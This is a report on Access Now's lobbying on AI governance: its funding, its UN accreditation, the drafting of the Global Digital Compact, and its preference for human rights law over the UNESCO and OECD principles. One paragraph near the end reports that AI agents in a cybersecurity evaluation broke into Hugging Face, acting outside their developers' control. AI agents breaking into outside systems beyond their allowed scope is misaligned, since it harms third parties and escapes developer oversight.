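# Access Now in United Nations, UNESCO and OECD work on AI governance

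## Who Access Now is and how an outside group can influence a UN text

Access Now is an international non-profit organisation that campaigns for digital rights, meaning human rights such as privacy and free expression as they apply to digital technology. Part of its work is to influence what governments write about artificial intelligence (AI) at the United Nations. It has focused mainly on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and AI that UN member states adopted in September 2024. It has also followed two bodies that grew out of the Compact, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted their own AI principles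 before the Compact, but there are far fewer records of Access Now's work on those.

Access Now has no vote in the UN, UNESCO or the OECD. How much it can influence a UN text depends on the UN's rules for outside groups and on the stage the draft has reached.

### Origins, money and RightsCon

Access Now traces its beginnings to the 2009 Iranian election, when a team of technologists helped people get back online while their government blocked access. It registered as a non-profit corporation in California that July. It now has more than 130 team members on five continents, with registered offices in the United States, Belgium and Costa Rica. It continues its emergency work through a helpline that gives activists and journalists digital security advice around the clock, in nine languages. Other staff make grants to smaller groups or lobby governments and companies. AI is one of ten programme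 areas, alongside internet shutdowns, spyware and data protection.

Access Now took in $16.8 million in 2024 and spent $15.8 million, according to its *Combined Financial Statements for the Years Ended December 31, 2024 and 2023* (2026). Government grants provided $8.3 million, about half of its income. It spent more in 2023, $18.5 million, mostly because event costs came to $2.5 million that year.

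The grant list on Access Now's *Funding* page runs to February 2026 and includes the foreign ministries of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, among others. Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, made the largest single grant since the start of 2023, $2.7 million in February 2025. Technology companies also gave money, including $300,000 from Meta for the helpline in March 2025 and $275,000 from Apple that July. Access Now's policy is to refuse money that may influence its priorities or policy positions, but some of its funders have a stake in the negotiations. Sweden was co-chairing the talks on the Compact in February 2024, when Sida gave Access Now $2.4 million, and Access Now lobbies for rules that would apply to companies on the list. This overlap does not show that the money changed any of Access Now's positions, but it is relevant to assessing the group's advocacy.

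Access Now is best known outside UN circles for RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that it has run since 2011. Officials, companies and campaigners meet there, and Access Now has repeatedly asked UN negotiators to make it one of the places where they gather views. The 2026 edition was due to open in Lusaka, Zambia, on 5 May, with more than 2,600 people expected in person and 1,100 online. A week earlier, the Zambian government announced a "postponement" that in practice cancelled the event.

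Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) blamed foreign interference for the cancellation of RightsCon. It said a Zambian ministry had told the organisers that Chinese diplomats objected to participants from Taiwan, and that the organisers learned informally that the event could go ahead only if they excluded those participants and moderated certain topics. In *Zambia* (2026), Human Rights Watch reported a similar account from a local organiser but could not independently verify a Chinese role. Li's November policy brief, *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (2026), considers both Chinese pressure and domestic politics before the country's general election. Zambia had co-chaired the Compact negotiations less than two years before. As a partial replacement, the organisers scheduled a 24-hour online summit with more than 50 sessions for 22 and 23 September (RightsCon, 2026).

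### What UN accreditation allows

The UN Charter lets the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 governments, arrange to consult non-governmental organisations. Access Now holds "special consultative status", the grade for groups with expertise in a few of the Council's fields. Access Now recounts in a 2016 blog post, *Strengthening our engagement at the U.N.*, that it first applied in 2013 and that the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, the group of governments that screens applicants, deferred its case four times. Its staff appeared before the committee twice and answered 18 questions in writing. ECOSOC granted the status in July 2016.

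ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) allows Access Now to send observers to public meetings of the Council and its commissions. Access Now may also submit written statements, which the UN Secretary-General circulates in full if they stay within 500 words for the Council or 1,500 for a commission. Commissions may hear it directly. As a group with special status, it may address the Council itself only if the committee recommends it and no subsidiary body covers its field. It cannot propose agenda items, which only large organisations with "general" status may do.

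UN conferences are somewhat more open. Accredited groups can attend, submit papers and, if the chair and the meeting agree, speak briefly. But governments have stated that such participation, "while welcome, does not entail a negotiating role", and the groups cannot vote. ECOSOC ranks the groups it consults below states that sit in on its deliberations without voting.

To keep this status, Access Now must report on its activities every four years and declare any government funding. ECOSOC can suspend or withdraw a group's accreditation for a pattern of acts contrary to the UN Charter, including "unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts" against member states. Access Now therefore relies on a committee of governments for its access, even though it criticises governments.

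ECOSOC's rules cover ECOSOC itself, its subsidiary bodies and UN conferences, but the Compact was a General Assembly text. The Assembly has no equivalent standing rules and sets the terms of access for each negotiation. UNESCO and the OECD have their own systems. Even without accreditation, Access Now had briefed the Human Rights Council and spoken at a UN forum before 2016. Access Now says accreditation added the chance to appear in person at public meetings and speak on the record.

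### From first consultation to adoption

The Global Digital Compact is a good example of how a UN text comes about, partly because its drafts are public only up to a certain point.

The UN Secretary-General proposed the Compact in 2021. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, then ran the process and wrote the drafts. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden held the role from October 2022, and those of Sweden and Zambia from October 2023. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a timeline by a digital policy observatory, lists the consultations that followed. Anyone could send written input until 30 April 2023. The co-facilitators held eight thematic sessions between March and June 2023, one of them on AI. In February 2024 they circulated a list of possible elements for the text, with comments due by 8 March.

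The Compact's zero draft, its first full version, appeared on 1 April 2024. The period before a zero draft is probably the best time for an outsider to introduce an idea, because afterwards governments mostly bargain over existing wording. The zero draft included both a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, and both now exist. The drafting stage was also a chance to get proposals left out. The Secretary-General had suggested a new annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which many internet organisations regarded as a rival to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's existing annual meeting on internet policy. The co-facilitators dropped it. In *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, counts this among the signs that the co-facilitators had listened to engineers, though ICANN has an obvious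 interest in that reading.

Governments then held three readings of the zero draft, on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May. The co-facilitators revised it three times between May and July, and the zero draft and all three revisions are on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page. At this stage an outside group can compare versions, see what has been removed and send replacement wording to the co-facilitators or to sympathetic governments. The last round of stakeholder consultations before the summer took place in May.

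In July the co-facilitators put Revision 3 under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a member state objects before a deadline. The General Assembly first used this method during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024), which gives the window for objections as 72 hours. ICANN's dates for the window are 12 July to 3 p.m. in New York on 16 July. Because only member states can object, a campaigner with an objection has to find a government willing to raise it. ICANN worked through governments by holding webinars on each draft, so that people could alert their own, and by having its staff speak with diplomats in New York.

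At least one state objected. Under the procedure, an objection reopens only the disputed passages, but outsiders did not know which ones those were. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), from DNSRF, a research group that studies the domain name system, describes how internet policy specialists learned what they could from a government official's remark on a mailing list. The UN held one more open consultation, on 22 August, where participants read out two-minute statements. An unofficial copy of Revision 4 became public six days later. By then, negotiators had replaced a reference to legality, necessity and proportionality, the usual human rights tests for restricting internet access, with weaker wording about national legislation and international law. Nobody outside the talks had been able to comment on that change while states were negotiating it.

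The General Assembly adopted the Compact by consensus, meaning without a vote on the text, on 22 September 2024. The Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on international cooperation. Consensus gives each government some power to hold up a sentence it dislikes, and negotiators often weaken the sentence to reach agreement. An outside group may therefore need only one friendly delegation to keep a phrase under discussion for a while, but it may also lose the phrase if a single delegation objects.

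These private exchanges also make influence difficult to measure, because a conversation with a diplomat, unlike a written submission, usually leaves no public record. If a phrase that Access Now proposed appears in a later draft, a government may have taken it from Access Now, another group or an older UN resolution.

### How much each kind of text binds

On its *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page, Access Now calls for global AI governance frameworks that are "binding, enforceable, and rooted in human rights law". The Compact is not binding. The kinds of text that matter to Access Now's advocacy differ in legal force and in whether anyone follows up on them.

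| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | States that join it | Yes | For the Covenant, a committee of independent experts reviews reports from states |
| General Assembly resolution | Mainly UN member states | Generally no, except on internal UN matters such as the budget | No standing body; the Assembly can ask the Secretary-General to report |
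| Global Digital Compact | UN member states; others may endorse it | No | The General Assembly plans a high-level review at its session beginning in 2027 |
| UNESCO recommendation, such as the 2021 text on AI ethics | Mainly UNESCO member states | No | UNESCO, using periodic reports from states |
| OECD recommendation, such as the 2019 text on AI | OECD members and other countries that adhere to it | No | An OECD committee monitors progress and reports to the organisation's council |
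| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | States and companies | No | No enforcement body; a UN expert group promotes them and can write to governments and companies |

"Compact" has no fixed meaning in international law. The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of a resolution, so it has the legal weight of a resolution. Voluntary texts can also come with binding duties. UNESCO's constitution requires member states to put each recommendation before their national authorities and report on what they did, though they need not follow the recommendation itself. When a voluntary text repeats a duty from a treaty, states that joined the treaty are already bound by that duty.

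### How Access Now uses the openings

Access Now's own written submissions show most clearly what it wants, since nobody else had to agree to them. On 8 March 2024, the last day for comments before the zero draft, Access Now (2024) answered an online form from the UN's technology envoy. It chose "disagree" when asked whether the proposed elements captured the key priorities, and it edited the wording of individual principles. For example, it wanted "secure" in place of "safe" because lawmakers tend to use "safe" when they discuss protecting children online. Elsewhere it copied passages from a General Assembly resolution on digital technologies that states had recently adopted by consensus. This is a common technique in UN lobbying, because a government will find it awkward to reject words that it accepted a few months before.

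Oral statements are shorter and more general. In Access Now's *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact* (2023), delivered in New York on 3 February, Laura O'Brien asked for "do no harm" as a first principle of technological development. Her colleague Peter Micek then asked the co-facilitators practical questions, starting with when drafts would appear. He told them that civil society groups had "limited capacity and scant resources" and were trying to follow several UN processes at once. A policy analyst delivered Access Now's *Oral Statement Inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) in Geneva on 7 July, during the session on human rights. Two weeks later, O'Brien was at UN headquarters for talks on digital security. Access Now's *Oral Statement at the United Nations Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) drew on consultations with other groups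 as well as its own views.

Joint letters give up some of that precision to gain more signatories. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published the *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* on 19 July 2024, signed by Access Now, 34 other organisations and two individuals. The signatories complained that Revision 3, unlike the earlier versions, was not public, and asked how civil society could endorse "a text that has been negotiated only among States". They also objected to moving digital policy to New York, where the UN gives civil society less access than the forums they were used to. They quoted Revision 3 paragraph by paragraph, so they had evidently obtained a copy, but such leaks mainly help groups that already have contacts inside a negotiation. The letter alone does not show which demands Access Now wrote and which it simply accepted.

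The same problem arises with the Global Digital Rights Coalition, a standing alliance of civil society organisations from richer and poorer countries. It began as a coalition for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process on digital development that started with summits in 2003 and 2005 and had its twenty-year review in 2025. In early 2026 the members widened its mandate to cover how governments carry out the results of that review and of the Compact, including the Global Dialogue. Global Partners Digital's *GDRC Statement Joint Submission to the AI Global Dialogue* (2026) describes the change and lists the 25 organisations, including Access Now, that wrote the coalition's submission to the Dialogue in May 2026. Eleven of the 25 had signed the July 2024 letter.

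## Why Access Now prefers human rights law to the UNESCO and OECD principles

UNESCO and the OECD chose voluntary principles for AI. Access Now argues that governments should start from international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect people's rights. It also wants new binding rules where that law is too general for AI. It made the argument in two documents in 2018 and again, in harsher terms, in 2024.

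The earlier document, the Toronto Declaration (2018), concentrates on machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) and on one right, the right to equality and non-discrimination. Access Now and Amnesty International led the drafting, and more than 30 experts worked on the text together the day before its launch at RightsCon on 16 May, according to Access Now (2018). Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, endorsed it at once.

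In November 2018, Access Now published a broader study, *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author. The study goes through most of the rights in the main UN documents and describes how AI could interfere with each one.

### The case for starting from human rights law

Access Now argues that governments have already defined human rights and agreed to them, whereas a company can decide for itself what an ethical principle such as "fairness" means. For example, the Toronto Declaration takes its definition of discrimination from the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who oversee the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The definition covers any distinction, on grounds such as race or sex, that has the "purpose or effect" of impairing someone's rights. Andersen explains that an AI system can produce racially biased results even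 if its developers leave race out, because income or postal code can stand in for it. Since the definition includes effects, those results could count as discrimination even if the developers meant no harm.

The next premise is that states already owe duties under this law, whether or not they have passed any rules on AI. Andersen applies this to software that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. She argues that a high score attributes future guilt to the defendant and may therefore interfere with the presumption of innocence, which the Covenant protects. A state cannot escape such duties by hiring a contractor to build the system. It must also protect people from discrimination by private companies, and the Toronto Declaration calls for states to do this partly through binding laws.

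The last premise is that ethics guidelines lack enforcement and remedy. A company that breaks its own principles usually owes nothing to the person it has harmed. Human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy, and the Toronto Declaration lists as remedies compensation, sanctions against those responsible and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. People can use this right only if they know a machine helped decide their case. The declaration therefore asks states to disclose where they use machine learning and, in high-risk settings, to avoid systems that nobody can explain. Andersen wanted people to be able to appeal individual decisions and to contest the use of a system altogether.

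In 2018 Andersen called ethics and human rights "mutually reinforcing". A company could promise to avoid bias, for example, and discrimination law would give that promise a fixed meaning. Access Now's tone had changed by 2024, when its *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* described the 2018 guidelines as "toothless".

The premise about enforcement is the most open to challenge, because human rights law is often hard to enforce too. The Human Rights Committee, for instance, cannot make states comply. Andersen accepts part of this point, and where national law is weak she relies on the moral authority of human rights and on "naming and shaming" violators. But campaigners can also shame a government that ignores a UNESCO recommendation. A treaty is a clear advantage mainly in countries that have joined it and whose courts will apply it. Of the two countries with the most advanced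 AI industries, China has not ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has not ratified the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights.

Existing law is also general. It prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, for example, but doesn't list forbidden AI systems, so Access Now asks for new rules even though it argues that the law already applies. In 2024 it wanted the UN to define which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights and then take steps to prohibit them. It suggested biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. In Geneva in July 2026, Access Now again called for "binding legal standards" on surveillance technology and AI.

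### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Access Now also had direct experience of a voluntary body, the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups set up in 2016 to develop good practice. Access Now already had doubts about relying on ethics when it joined. Its *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* states that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and need binding safeguards alongside them. Access Now staff member Fanny Hidvegi was then in the European Union expert group that wrote the "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI".

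Access Now announced its resignation from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. It complained in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now, which by then wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

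Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that it worked closely with technology companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*. The Partnership had also taken at least one firm position that Access Now would welcome, opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. But a position paper does not bind member companies, and the letter gives no examples that would let an outsider judge how they had behaved.

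The letter also rejects "an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach" in favour of human rights impact assessments and red lines. (In a regulatory sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with looser rules.) The letter's position is stricter than that of the 2018 report, in which Andersen accepted that AI uses carry different risks and that companies' precautions should depend on the context. Regulators could combine the two positions by banning a few uses and checking the rest in proportion to their risk, but that system would still be partly risk-based.

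### UNESCO's Recommendation

In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked for a text on AI ethics. A group of 24 experts published a first draft on 15 May 2020 and invited the public to comment until 31 July, as Computer Weekly (2020) reported. Their revised version, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is dated 7 September. Governments negotiated the final wording in two rounds of meetings in 2021 and adopted it on 23 November.

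Global Partners Digital (GPD), which later coordinated coalition work with Access Now, answered the public consultation on the draft and asked for more human rights language (GPD, 2020). The following April, GPD's *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) made a case very close to Access Now's. GPD argued that a separate ethical framework implies that human rights law is inadequate, and that some governments would use such a framework to avoid their legal obligations. The draft also contained undefined terms, such as "quality of life" and "just" societies, which each state could interpret as it liked.

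In a second post, on the final text (2021), GPD welcomed that ethics now mostly supplemented human rights instead of replacing them. One earlier version had suggested that ethics should fill gaps in the human rights framework. GPD still worried about the undefined terms and saw a risk that UNESCO's planned "ethical impact assessment" would distract governments and companies from assessments based purely on human rights.

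UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, contains several measures that Access Now had asked of governments in general. One provision is that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour, usually to decide how to treat them. The Recommendation also provides that people should have an effective remedy for discrimination by algorithms and a way to ask a member of staff to review a decision. However, it has no body that could order a government to provide these things, since states apply the whole text "on a voluntary basis".

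Access Now has no known submission, drafting seat or public statement on the UNESCO text from the time it was under negotiation. Digital Watch's profile of the organisation mentions comments sent to the Council of Europe, the Australian government and the EU's expert group, but none to UNESCO or the OECD. The profile gives only examples, and Access Now may have commented privately. Still, GPD's criticism is not Access Now's, and neither it nor the sentence on mass surveillance is evidence of Access Now's influence.

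### The OECD principles

The OECD moved faster. It says a proposal from an expert group it formed in 2018 became the basis for the AI principles that governments adopted in May 2019. These consist of five recommendations on national policy and five principles for trustworthy AI, which cover matters such as human rights, transparency and accountability. Governments updated them in May 2024, partly to account for generative AI, which produces text and images.

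Civil society takes part in this work through the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which can nominate experts. The OECD lists more than 50 members of the original group, none of them from Access Now. CSISAC had two seats, held by its secretary and by Marc Rotenberg of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. The advisory body for business had four. The invited experts included people from companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as the head of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group.

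Rotenberg wanted the OECD to involve the public more. In November 2018, he urged member countries to endorse the Universal Guidelines for AI, which more than 50 non-governmental organisations had supported (EPIC, 2018). Access Now has no known submission or statement on the 2019 principles or the 2024 update. CSISAC could have passed on Access Now's views, but there is no evidence that it did.

### A floor for binding law, and a disappointing treaty

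Access Now took a position on both texts after their adoption, in a joint letter about the AI convention that the Council of Europe was drafting. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), signed on 28 January by Access Now and six other organisations, including GPD, asked the drafters to build on "previously established global norms", including the OECD principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. The groups saw these voluntary texts as the minimum a binding treaty should offer, because governments had already accepted them.

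The groups wanted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence to cover public and private bodies "without blanket exemptions", and to include AI for national security. But the final text, which opened for signature in September 2024, leaves out national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect national security. States must address risks from private companies, but can do so through measures other than the convention's own obligations.

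In its 2024 article, Access Now wrote that the exemptions in the convention and in the EU's AI Act "make a mockery" of their claims to protect rights. It pointed out that Israel had signed the convention while using AI targeting systems in Gaza. However, the convention binds only states that have ratified it, not those that have only signed it, and it needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

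This is awkward for Access Now's general argument, because on mass surveillance the voluntary UNESCO text is more direct than the binding convention, which bans no specific use of AI. Governments probably find it easier to accept strong wording when no court will apply it to them. GPD noted that many states stressed during the UNESCO talks that the instrument was entirely voluntary. Access Now could reply that the exemptions are at fault, and that even a limited treaty gives people legal protection in the areas it covers. But if states weaken a text in exchange for making it binding, campaigners have to decide which exemptions they would accept, and the 2024 article does not discuss that choice.

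Voluntary texts can also be agreed faster. UNESCO adopted its Recommendation 20 months after appointing its experts, and the OECD took about a year, while a treaty has to be ratified in each country after governments have agreed on the wording. Voluntary texts can also cover more countries. Although GPD was critical of the ethics approach, in April 2021 it valued UNESCO as a forum open to all states at a time when the most advanced work on binding rules was European. The United States was outside UNESCO from 2019 to 2023, however, so it was not among the members that adopted the text. GPD also expected governments without AI laws of their own to look to the Recommendation for guidance.

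Some voluntary wording does later become law. The definitions of an AI system in the EU's AI Act and in the Council of Europe convention both closely follow the OECD's. A definition is relatively uncontroversial, though, so its adoption is weaker evidence that voluntary principles can become law than a ban on mass surveillance would be. Access Now has continued to judge voluntary declarations by whether they lead to action. In *AI Action Summit*, its response to the 2025 Paris meeting of governments and companies, Access Now found good intentions in the final statement but called it "devoid of tangible action".

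### Why companies are the hard case

Private companies build most of the systems that worry Access Now, but human rights treaties bind states. Andersen blurs this distinction when she writes that respect for human rights "is required of both governments and companies alike". Her source for companies' duties is the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The press release for the Toronto Declaration similarly presents the Declaration as offering a "legally binding" framework. The Declaration itself is not binding, though the treaties it cites are.

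The Toronto Declaration distinguishes the "obligations" of states from the "responsibilities" of companies, and connects the two through the state's duty to protect people from private discrimination. A treaty binds a government, which then passes a law that binds the company. This route is legally sound, but it depends on governments being willing to legislate.

Where they are not willing, Access Now falls back on voluntary standards. Both 2018 documents ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence in line with the UN Guiding Principles. A company should identify the harm its system may do, prevent or reduce that harm, track the results, and tell the public what it found. Andersen adds that it should stop using a system in any setting where it cannot reduce the risk enough. In 2024 Access Now reminded large AI developers that many of them had promised to follow the Guiding Principles.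 Those promises are voluntary, which is the weakness Access Now sees in ethics guidelines, though the rights involved are at least defined elsewhere in law.

Voluntary standards for companies also differ from one another. France made a form of due diligence compulsory for its largest companies in 2017, six years after the UN endorsed the Guiding Principles. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies are also voluntary, but governments that adhere to them must run offices that hear complaints and offer mediation, though these offices cannot order a company to pay compensation. The OECD has since published guidance on applying due diligence to AI. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, was disappointed that the guidance does not spell out the many human and environmental risks, but still called it a useful resource in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

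### The dispute with AI safety groups

Access Now's 2024 article also criticises organisations that campaign on "AI safety", especially the risk that very capable systems could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Like Access Now, these organisations want governments to pay more attention to the dangers of AI. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

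Access Now objects to these groups' values and to their effect on policy. It calls their approach "radically utilitarian" and incompatible with human rights. The two do conflict in principle, because a utilitarian adds up gains and losses across everyone and could therefore accept violating one person's rights to benefit the majority. Access Now also argues that these groups distract regulators from present harms, such as surveillance and online abuse, with "science fiction risks that will never materialize". It notes that they have billionaire backers. Access Now itself takes money from technology companies, and neither fact shows that an argument is wrong.

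An AI disaster that killed people would violate their right to life, whatever the philosophy of those who had warned about it, so the objection to utilitarianism is not a reason to dismiss the risks. Access Now also does a good deal of forecasting itself. Andersen discussed autonomous weapons under the right to life, imagined cities policed by "robocops", and recommended research into whether future AI could "facilitate war or conflict globally". If rights groups may plan for harms that have not yet happened, they cannot dismiss the harms that safety groups predict just because those have not happened yet.

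The claim about distraction is more plausible, since officials have limited time and a small civil society group can follow only a few negotiations. But the article gives no evidence that work on future risks has reduced action on present ones. Some measures would also address both. Andersen recommends independent audits and a halt to systems whose risks are too high, as do many people who worry about catastrophic risk.

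The word "never" is the hardest part to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR reported that August. The break-in fell far short of the catastrophes that safety groups warn about. Access Now can still argue that governments neglect surveillance, but it can no longer treat AI systems acting outside their developers' control as science fiction.

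## What Access Now asked of the Global Digital Compact and what it got

Access Now made its case for human rights law in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, from the first consultations in early 2023 to adoption in September 2024. It started with general principles, then asked for bans on particular technologies and proposed its own wording. States accepted several of the principles but none of the bans.

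### From principles to bans

At a consultation in New York on 3 February 2023, Access Now asked states to agree on "do no harm", human rights due diligence in digital development, and more corporate accountability across borders. It did not mention AI or name any technology it wanted banned.

Access Now wrote a blunter statement for Marwa Fatafta, its interim policy director, to deliver at a session on human rights online on 8 May, but she did not deliver it. In the statement, Access Now argued that "we do not need new rights for the cyber sphere", nor another declaration implying that existing law falls short. It wanted governments to provide money and laws to protect the rights people already have, and to ban some surveillance technologies where necessary. It also doubted UN promises. It had helped lead an earlier UN roundtable on digital human rights, and thought the participants had moved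 on too quickly.

On 25 May, Access Now's surveillance campaigner, Rand Hammoud, addressed the diplomats. She asked for an immediate moratorium on the export, sale, transfer, servicing and use of targeted surveillance technology, including spyware that secretly takes over a phone, until rigorous human rights safeguards existed. She also asked governments to ban spyware outright where there was evidence of abuse. That day, Access Now and its partners had revealed that spyware was used against 12 targets, including UN officials, in the conflict between Armenia and Azerbaijan, the first documented case in a war.

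Many other groups worked on the same subject. Amnesty International published a joint submission on targeted surveillance that 55 civil society organisations made to the Compact. Access Now and four other groups also asked for the moratorium, in almost the same words, in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Civil Society Input Pact for the Future*. They wanted any rules on AI to cover national security, counter-terrorism and immigration, where they thought the threat to rights was greatest.

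By 8 March 2024, when Access Now commented on the planned structure of the Compact, it had added to its demands a ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric tools that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeting in public places. The ban would have no exemptions for police, border control or security agencies. It would also prevent private companies from using the tools for such surveillance in public places, and government agencies from getting around the ban by obtaining companies' data. States were probably least likely to accept this demand, since many police forces already use facial recognition.

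### The clause on AI that cannot comply with human rights law

Access Now had a better chance with wording that states had already accepted. The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213 by consensus on 19 December 2023. Czechia initiated the resolution and submitted it with Mexico, South Africa, the Maldives and others, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN General Assembly adopts the first resolution on human rights* (2023).

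Paragraph 20(b) of the UN General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023) calls on states, and on others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease" using any AI application if it is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or creates undue risks for people's rights. The call applies "unless and until the adequate safeguards" are in place.

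Access Now proposed the clause for the Compact's commitments on AI, but ended its quotation just before the condition about adequate safeguards. This changes the clause's meaning. The condition makes sense mainly for applications that pose undue risks, since no safeguard would be adequate for one that cannot comply with human rights law. But a government could use it to defend almost any system by pointing to some safeguards. The omission fitted Access Now's view that no safeguard could make biometric surveillance fully safe. Access Now said it was "adapting" the resolution, but states had not agreed to the shorter version.

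Thirteen days later, on 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, on AI and sustainable development, without a vote. The United States led the resolution and more than 120 other countries backed it, according to Mishra's UN News report, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Paragraph 5 of the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains the clause without the condition about safeguards and gives special attention to the rights of people in vulnerable situations.

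Access Now's submission almost certainly did not influence this improvement. The draft resolution containing the clause is dated 11 March, three days after the submission, and already had 55 sponsors, including the co-facilitators' governments, Sweden and Zambia.

The resolution, however, limited the "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems it discussed to those "in the non-military domain", a restriction that the earlier resolution 78/213 does not contain. Access Now and eight other groups objected in April in a joint statement, Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*. They argued that blanket military and national security exemptions are inconsistent with international law, and that military AI needs safety standards at least as much as civilian AI does. They also pointed out that the resolution gives no test for distinguishing military from civilian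 AI, although the same system can often serve both purposes.

The point about dual-use systems is the most convincing, because a government could describe a surveillance system as military and then use it on civilians. The legal point is weaker, because leaving military AI out of a resolution does not exempt armies from human rights law or the laws of war. States also discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum, and some probably would not have supported a text that covered their armed forces.

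Otherwise the nine groups were pleased with paragraph 5. They urged states to use it in the Compact and go further by banning AI that is claimed to detect people's emotions or gender. They also criticised the resolution for promising "stronger partnerships" with poorer countries instead of money, and for treating AI as a solution to problems, such as climate change, that persist for lack of political will. That month, Global Partners Digital's *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) recommended building on the clause by naming the technologies or uses it covers. This would have dealt with the clause's main practical weakness, that nobody is responsible for deciding which systems are "impossible to operate" lawfully.

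On 19 July, Access Now and its allies tried again in a joint brief on Revision 3, published by ECNL. They were now asking for more than states had agreed to in the two resolutions. Their version covered all "new and emerging digital technologies" rather than only AI, and it would have committed technology companies as well as states. The brief also cited the wrong source for the clause, giving paragraph 5 of resolution 78/213, which is about violence online, instead of paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265. A diplomat who checked the citation could have wrongly concluded that the groups had no precedent.

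Another awkward reference in the brief is to resolution 78/265, which it recommends for its list of the stages in an AI system's life cycle, from design to decommissioning. The sentence that lists them also contains the military exclusion that Access Now and several of the other signatories had criticised in April.

The adopted Compact does not contain the clause, as Access Now and more than 20 other signatories pointed out in a joint statement after the adoption, ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. Civil society groups asked in April and again in July for the clause to be added, so it was evidently missing from both the zero draft and Revision 3. The co-facilitators may never have included it, rather than deciding to delete it.

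The adopted Compact includes the military exclusion that Access Now disliked in resolution 78/265, but leaves out the part of the resolution that Access Now wanted. Paragraph 4 of the adopted version confines the Compact's commitments to "the non-military domain". In Revision 2, dated 26 June, the same paragraph sets out the Compact's goal without that limit.

### Why the missing clause matters

None of the three texts is binding, but the Compact did not repeal either resolution, so a campaigner can still quote the clause to a government that supported it. The clause is mostly a request that states stop doing things that human rights law already forbids, so its omission from the Compact does not make any AI system lawful.

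The loss matters more in later negotiations, because diplomats tend to start from the latest prominent text that everyone has accepted. In December 2025, for example, governments finished the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) repeats almost word for word the adopted Compact's sentence about the "pace and power of emerging technologies" and the risks they create, as well as its aim of an "inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space". If the Compact had included the clause on AI, negotiators could have copied that too.

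A government that dislikes the clause can also now argue that states considered AI at length in 2024 and chose not to repeat it. The joint statement raised this concern when it said that the Compact "risks being misinterpreted as undermining baseline standards".

Repetition can also have some legal weight. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can sometimes be evidence that a rule of customary law is emerging. Two resolutions within three months are weak evidence of such a rule, and a third text would not have established one. But campaigners who want binding limits on AI would rather have an unbroken series of texts to cite. In resolution 78/213, the Assembly decided to return to the subject at its session beginning in September 2025, which gave them another chance.

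### The other demands and the final text

Access Now's other main demands had mixed results.

| What Access Now asked for | What the adopted Compact contains | Result |
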